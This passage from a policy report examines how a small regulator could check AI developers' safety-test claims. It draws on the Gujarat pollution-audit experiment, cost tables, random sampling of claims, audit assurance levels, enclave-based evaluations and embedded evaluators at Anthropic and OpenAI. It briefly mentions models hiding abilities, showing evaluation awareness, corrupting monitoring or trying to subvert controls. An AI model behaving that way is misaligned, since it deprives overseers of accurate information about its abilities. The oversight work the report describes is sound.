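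Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system with the regulator. They took all 473 factories in two regions that had to have an audit, and applied new rules to a randomly chosen half for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
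- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings in the other half of the sample, which was still under the old rules. The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys show what auditors had been doing.

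| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met this limit, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. The invented readings were usually just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

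The factories then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a fall of 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The worst polluters had the most reason to fear better information, because the regulator was much more likely to act on large breaches. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator warned it of closure or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent of the time for small breaches.

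### What the repeat measurements contributed

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers' repeat measurements, because every factory under the new rules got all of the changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately.

Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which is weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules if engineers had recently checked one of their readings there, but Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They expect such checks alone to achieve little, because an auditor whom the factory can dismiss still profits from a reputation for leniency.

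*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled how often a regulator's staff inspected factories, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on the factories it suspected most, visiting some of them ten times a year, and the researchers estimated that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

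The two findings are compatible. Random checks can keep auditors honest because any of their readings might be repeated, but they are a poor way to find the worst offenders, most of whom the regulator already suspects. An AI regulator could choose at random which reported scores to verify and use its judgment to decide which models to test in depth. Its judgment may be less reliable than that of the pollution inspectors, who had years of experience with the same factories and still often had poor information about how much a factory polluted.

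Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. The new guidelines also required a second check of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. Nivit Kumar Yadav, an expert on industrial pollution, said in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that earlier audits had produced useful information that went unused in reports. He wants industries to publish their main environmental data.

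AI developers also choose which outsiders examine their models, and sometimes give them money or free access. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors, but the Gujarat results support both proposals.

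Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and engineering colleges with no commercial stake in the audits could check their work. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a regulator chose at random among three or four, a developer could still try to stay on good terms with all of them. Government testers such as UK AISI are the closest equivalent to the engineering colleges, though UK AISI also needs the developers' consent.

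### The limits of the comparison with drug approval

Some experts have proposed an "FDA for AI" that would have to approve each frontier model before release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the conditions that make drug approval work and find that frontier AI often lacks them.

Drug approval needs a clearly defined product, and the molecule sold in a pharmacy is the same one that patients took in the trials. Heron's developer, however, may retrain the model, change its safeguards or give it new tools after release, and a regulator would have to decide which of these changes made it a new product.

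It also needs known harms that scientists can measure. A new drug might damage the liver, and researchers have standard measurements and statistics for that risk. There is no accepted way to convert a score of 23 puzzles out of 40 into the probability of an attack on a hospital network. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that risks from AI may spread from one user to others, which is less common with medicines.

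The regulator must be able to tell that a test took place. Drug trials are hard to run in secret because they involve hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, but an AI developer can run a chemistry test on a model overnight without anyone outside the company knowing.

AI fits some of the other conditions better. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that drug approval depends partly on the industry having a manageable number of firms, and only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the FDA's trust, because they will need its approval for their next product. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have the same reason if a regulator could block the next one. Volkswagen's confession followed a threat to its next models, which suggests that this pressure can be strong.

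For now, the comparison with the FDA better supports copying its access to complete records than its power to approve products. A regulator can list every test without agreeing with the developer on what counts as dangerous, but it would need a defensible standard before refusing to approve a model. An approval system could still become workable as AI testing matures, since the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of drug trials.

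### Repeating a test in software

AI regulators can repeat a test more exactly than the engineers in Gujarat could. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer may get different readings ten days apart. If Heron's developer keeps the exact checkpoint and harness, a regulator can test the same model under the same conditions months later, though the answers may still vary by chance.

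It would also be cheap. At UK AISI's average price, repeating a fifth of Heron's 400 attempts would cost about $800 in computing, without a visit to the company. The reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory, including the equipment some factories bought to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI tests, whose benefits would depend on how much harm they prevented.

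The low price does not include staff or access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A regulator can start with re-runs well before that level is feasible, because they require less trust in the company's account than a summary does. It should also change the conditions in some re-runs, for example by giving Heron new puzzles of similar difficulty. Those scores would be harder to compare with the developer's, just as a car's results on the road are harder to compare with its results on rollers.

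## Which checks can a small regulator afford?

Re-running part of Heron's test takes little computing, but staff need days to set up the harness, read the transcripts and discuss any difference in results with the company. A regulator with a dozen technical staff therefore has to ration their time more carefully than its computing budget, at least for the simpler checks.

### What each check costs

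The table ranks six checks by the staff time they would take for one model. The staff days, the number of runs and the $50,000 for white-box work are assumptions. The price per run is the $10 that UK AISI paid on average for hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Check | Staff days | Computing | Access needed | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | 4 | None | The developer's report, safety framework and written answers | Missing facts, conclusions that go beyond the evidence |
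| Interviews | 5 | None | Staff who ran the tests or decided on the release | Tests missing from the log, rules changed after the result |
| Sampled logs | 6 | Almost none | Test logs and transcripts | Selective reporting |
| Re-runs | 8 | $800 for 80 runs | The tested version, the tasks and the developer's harness | Wrong scores, lucky runs |
| Fresh elicitation | 40 | $20,000 for 2,000 runs | A version without safeguards, ideally with permission to train it | Weak elicitation |
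| White-box work | 60 | $50,000 | The model's weights or internal activity | Hidden ability, unspoken evaluation awareness |

Judging by other published costs, $20,000 may be too low for demanding tests. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 and $26,000 on two runs of its games with GPT-6 Astra. METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its Hugging Face investigation. If a task needs a billion tokens, one attempt would cost at least $200 at UK AISI's price, and 2,000 attempts would cost at least $400,000. For tests that long, a small regulator's budget would limit its testing before its staffing did.

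Desk review is the cheapest check, but it can still find serious faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the questions, all of which a reviewer can assess without running the model.

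METR's reviewers had more to read than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they had five passages that Anthropic removed from the published version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An official with the power to demand information could ask for the same material before spending anything on tests.

### How many claims to check

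A long safety report may contain 100 claims that an official could check against the developer's records, such as which model version the testers used or how many attempts they allowed. At a quarter of a day each, checking them all would take 25 days. The official can check a random sample instead.

Suppose one claim in ten is flawed. The chance that 22 randomly chosen claims are all sound is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or about 10 per cent. So 22 checks find at least one flawed claim about 90 per cent of the time. (In a report with exactly 100 claims the chance is slightly higher, 93 per cent, because the official never draws the same claim twice.)

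But if only one of the 100 claims is flawed, checking 22 gives the official a 22 per cent chance of finding it. The official would have to check 90 claims to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

Random checks are therefore good at catching repeated misreporting. A sample will probably include an example if Heron's developer routinely reports the lowest of several runs, but will probably miss the problem if the developer misreports only the one score that would require stricter safeguards. So an official should always check the few claims on which a release depends. For Heron's cyber risk, these are the score, the scoring rule, the version tested and the threshold. The official can then draw the 22 random claims from the other 96.

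These figures hold only if checking a flawed claim always exposes the flaw. If it does so only half the time, and a tenth of the claims are flawed, the chance of finding at least one flaw falls from 90 to 68 per cent. Checking claims against the log also won't expose weak elicitation.

The official should also draw the sample only after the developer has handed over the report and the logs, so that the developer can't edit the entries that will be checked.

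### A year's work for 12 people

Suppose a regulator has 30 models to review and 12 technical staff who each work 220 days a year, or 2,640 working days in total.

Staff spend 18 days on each model: four on desk review, six on sampled logs and eight on re-runs. The 30 models take 540 days. Fresh elicitation on ten of them takes another 40 days each, which adds 400 days. The total is 940 days, or 36 per cent of the staff's time.

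Most of those ten places should go to models that scored close to a threshold or whose scores were still rising when the testers stopped. The regulator could choose one or two models at random, so that no developer can be sure of avoiding the deeper test.

The regulator needs the remaining 1,700 days to make the checks possible and to deal with the results. It could divide them as follows, again on assumed figures.

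| Other work | Days |
|---|---|
| Writing new tests and keeping harnesses up to date | 600 |
| Running and monitoring a secure test environment | 300 |
| Hiring, training and coordination with other agencies | 280 |
| Investigating incidents | 250 |
| Interviews for all 30 models | 150 |
| White-box work on two models | 120 |

Cutting the time for security would be risky, even in a busy year, as UK AISI's tests in July showed. Attackers also target testers. METR's *Updates* reports that in two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

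The plan also assumes that models arrive at a steady rate. If five arrived in the same fortnight and two of them needed fresh elicitation, the work would take 170 person-days, 90 for the basic checks and 80 for the elicitation. Twelve people have only 120 person-days in a fortnight, so they would be 50 short even if they dropped everything else. None of the jurisdictions covered here makes developers wait for such checks before releasing a model, so some of the models would be released unchecked.

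A regulator can prepare for this by deciding in advance which checks to postpone. Log sampling can wait until after a release if the developer has already sent fingerprints of its logs. Fresh elicitation is most useful before a release, while the developer can still add safeguards. If the regulator spent three staff days on the most important claims about each of the five models, and a total of 80 on elicitation, it would need 95 staff days and could finish within the fortnight.

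They could do so only if enough of them had the right skills. If just three of the 12 can run hacking tests, two models that each need 40 staff days of such tests would keep those three busy for more than five weeks. A regulator should therefore train some of its staff in more than one field and ask developers for early notice of release dates.

### How much confidence this buys

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that help a regulator decide how much it can claim after such checks. For each level, they specify how long an audit lasts, what the auditors can see and what they could still miss.

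| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with access to several versions through an API and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
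| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, computing records, interviews and some model internals | Careless safety work, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
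| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden models | New methods of evasion, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say these cost estimates are loose and very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

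The 18-day review borrows two methods from AAL-2, sampling logs and repeating some of the developer's tests, so it can catch cherry-picking in the tests it covers. But it is much too short to support a judgment about the whole company. If the regulator repeated Heron's cyber test and obtained a similar score, an official could fairly say so, but could not conclude from it that Heron's developer reports its results honestly.

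The costs support the same conclusion. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the 12 staff cost $3 million, or $100,000 for each of the 30 models. That is a third of the lowest estimate for AAL-1. Reusing tests may make the regulator more efficient than a private auditor, but probably not three times as efficient. Paying outside auditors for AAL-1 on all 30 models would cost between $9 million and $18 million, while CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million.

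A small regulator therefore has good reason to rely on other people for more of the work, as long as they are not the developer's own testers.

### Test packages from developers

Re-runs take eight days in the plan largely because the regulator's testers have to rebuild the original test set-up. The developer could do that work for them by supplying the tasks, harness, settings and scoring program in a package that runs with one command, and by keeping the tested version of the model available.

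OpenAI supplied part of such a package when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR access to the final version, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It also wrote a guide to help outside assessors set up its programming harness.

Continued access to the tested version matters as much as the software. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can't replicate a test if the developer has replaced the model with an update. Access to the same version also makes it harder for the developer to get away with reporting only its most convenient run.

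If packages cut each re-run from eight days to three, the regulator would save 150 days a year, enough to elicit the capabilities of almost four more models.

But rerunning a package reproduces the developer's mistakes along with its results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. A package built around such a test would give the same low score every time, even if the model could do far more with tools. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures, not just confirm the company's. The regulator therefore needs to be able to change the package, for example by raising the token limit or adding new puzzles.

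Developers will have to spend some engineering time on this and may worry about revealing their harness design. The extra work should be modest for a company that keeps good records, because its testers already needed all of these parts to run the test.

### Sharing tests and results

A regulator could also use results from other governments' testers. If UK AISI had already done fresh elicitation on five of the ten models in the plan, the regulator would save 175 days by spending five days reviewing each set of results instead of repeating the work.

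A small regulator could rely on other testers' results only if it knew how they had obtained them. State institutes in several countries have jointly tested AI agents, with Singapore's institute leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and UK AISI the work on cybersecurity. The institutes focused more on method than on scores because, according to AISI, earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to report enough for others to understand a result and use it responsibly. The post is part of a series that the EU's AI Office and the French and Singaporean institutes also contributed to.

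Confidentiality is harder to overcome. UK AISI may need a developer's permission to share what it finds in an unreleased model, and other governments can't base their plans on CAISI's secret results.

Sharing the tests themselves may be easier. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

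Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. A small regulator that could borrow such a set would save much of the time needed to write one. Borrowing from a company may not be quick, though. The partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before Scale published its first test. Scale also hopes to build more tests for the government, so it has an interest in presenting the first one as a success.

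The US government is building other shared resources. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, which houses CAISI, would grade models with exclusive data. CAISI also borrows evaluators from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A state regulator could similarly borrow specialists, perhaps from a public university.

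### Private tests on a private model

An ordinary test requires either the regulator to trust the developer with its private test puzzles or the developer to trust the regulator with the model's weights.

Secure computing can protect both sides' confidential material. The test runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. Each side submits its material and approves the code that will use it, and cryptographic checks confirm that the material stays private.

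In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial of this method with one of Google's Gemini models. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the work, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

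This was an advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used the same software on public data and GPT-2, an old public model. Neither side had confidential material to protect in that trial.

A regulator could use an enclave to keep each private test usable for more years. But the Gemini trial ran prompts on a light model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whereas Heron's puzzles need tools, a simulated network and up to two hours each, which would be harder to fit into an enclave. Charnock and colleagues note that existing enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. The trial's enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers still had to trust the technology Google provided.

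Privacy can also hide honest errors. Because OpenAI could examine the ARC-AGI-3 test, it noticed that the harness was discarding its model's reasoning. If a regulator made the same mistake inside an enclave, the developer would see only a surprisingly low score, or no score, and couldn't help find the fault.

CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) described plans to develop tests for cases where the model, data or questions must stay confidential, and to use the findings in voluntary standards. The centre no longer publishes its assessments, so other regulators may find it hard to learn from this work.

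### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could do much of what a small regulator can't, such as following a model through training or asking its testers what they left out.

The companies and the evaluators first had to agree on who controlled the reports. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

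Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its hardware, and have roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

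OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower agreements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's position at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with conditions on using what employees tell them |
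| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering its evaluators model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on the task. This access is valuable, but it is less than an employee has. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that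 only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This criticism matters more to a regulator. California's law penalises false statements about whether a developer follows its commitments, and an official there could read all four reports and still have to investigate that question from the beginning.

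Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it lets OpenAI block a true finding that only an employee could reveal. Apollo can partly remedy this by disclosing that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

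Money could also affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty for the work, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, with bad results. METR is better placed to resist pressure because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

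By December the pledges had given evaluators access but had produced few findings. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, though it did not identify them as the embedded team's work. Apollo plans two reports, but its four months at OpenAI will last until at least March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week project, so the project's findings could come sooner.

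METR's position at Anthropic has the main features of assurance level AAL-2, including contact with staff and direct access to internal evidence. OpenAI's projects go deeper than AAL-1 on particular subjects but are too narrow to give even moderate assurance about the company as a whole.

None of these evaluators works for a regulator. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, whereas an AI developer can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, so a regulator can't count on embedded evaluators when it plans next year's staffing. As each report appears, the regulator can use it to decide what to check in its own 18 days, starting with whatever the evaluators were not allowed to examine. In the EU, the AI Office could also formally ask the developer for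 the redacted passages.
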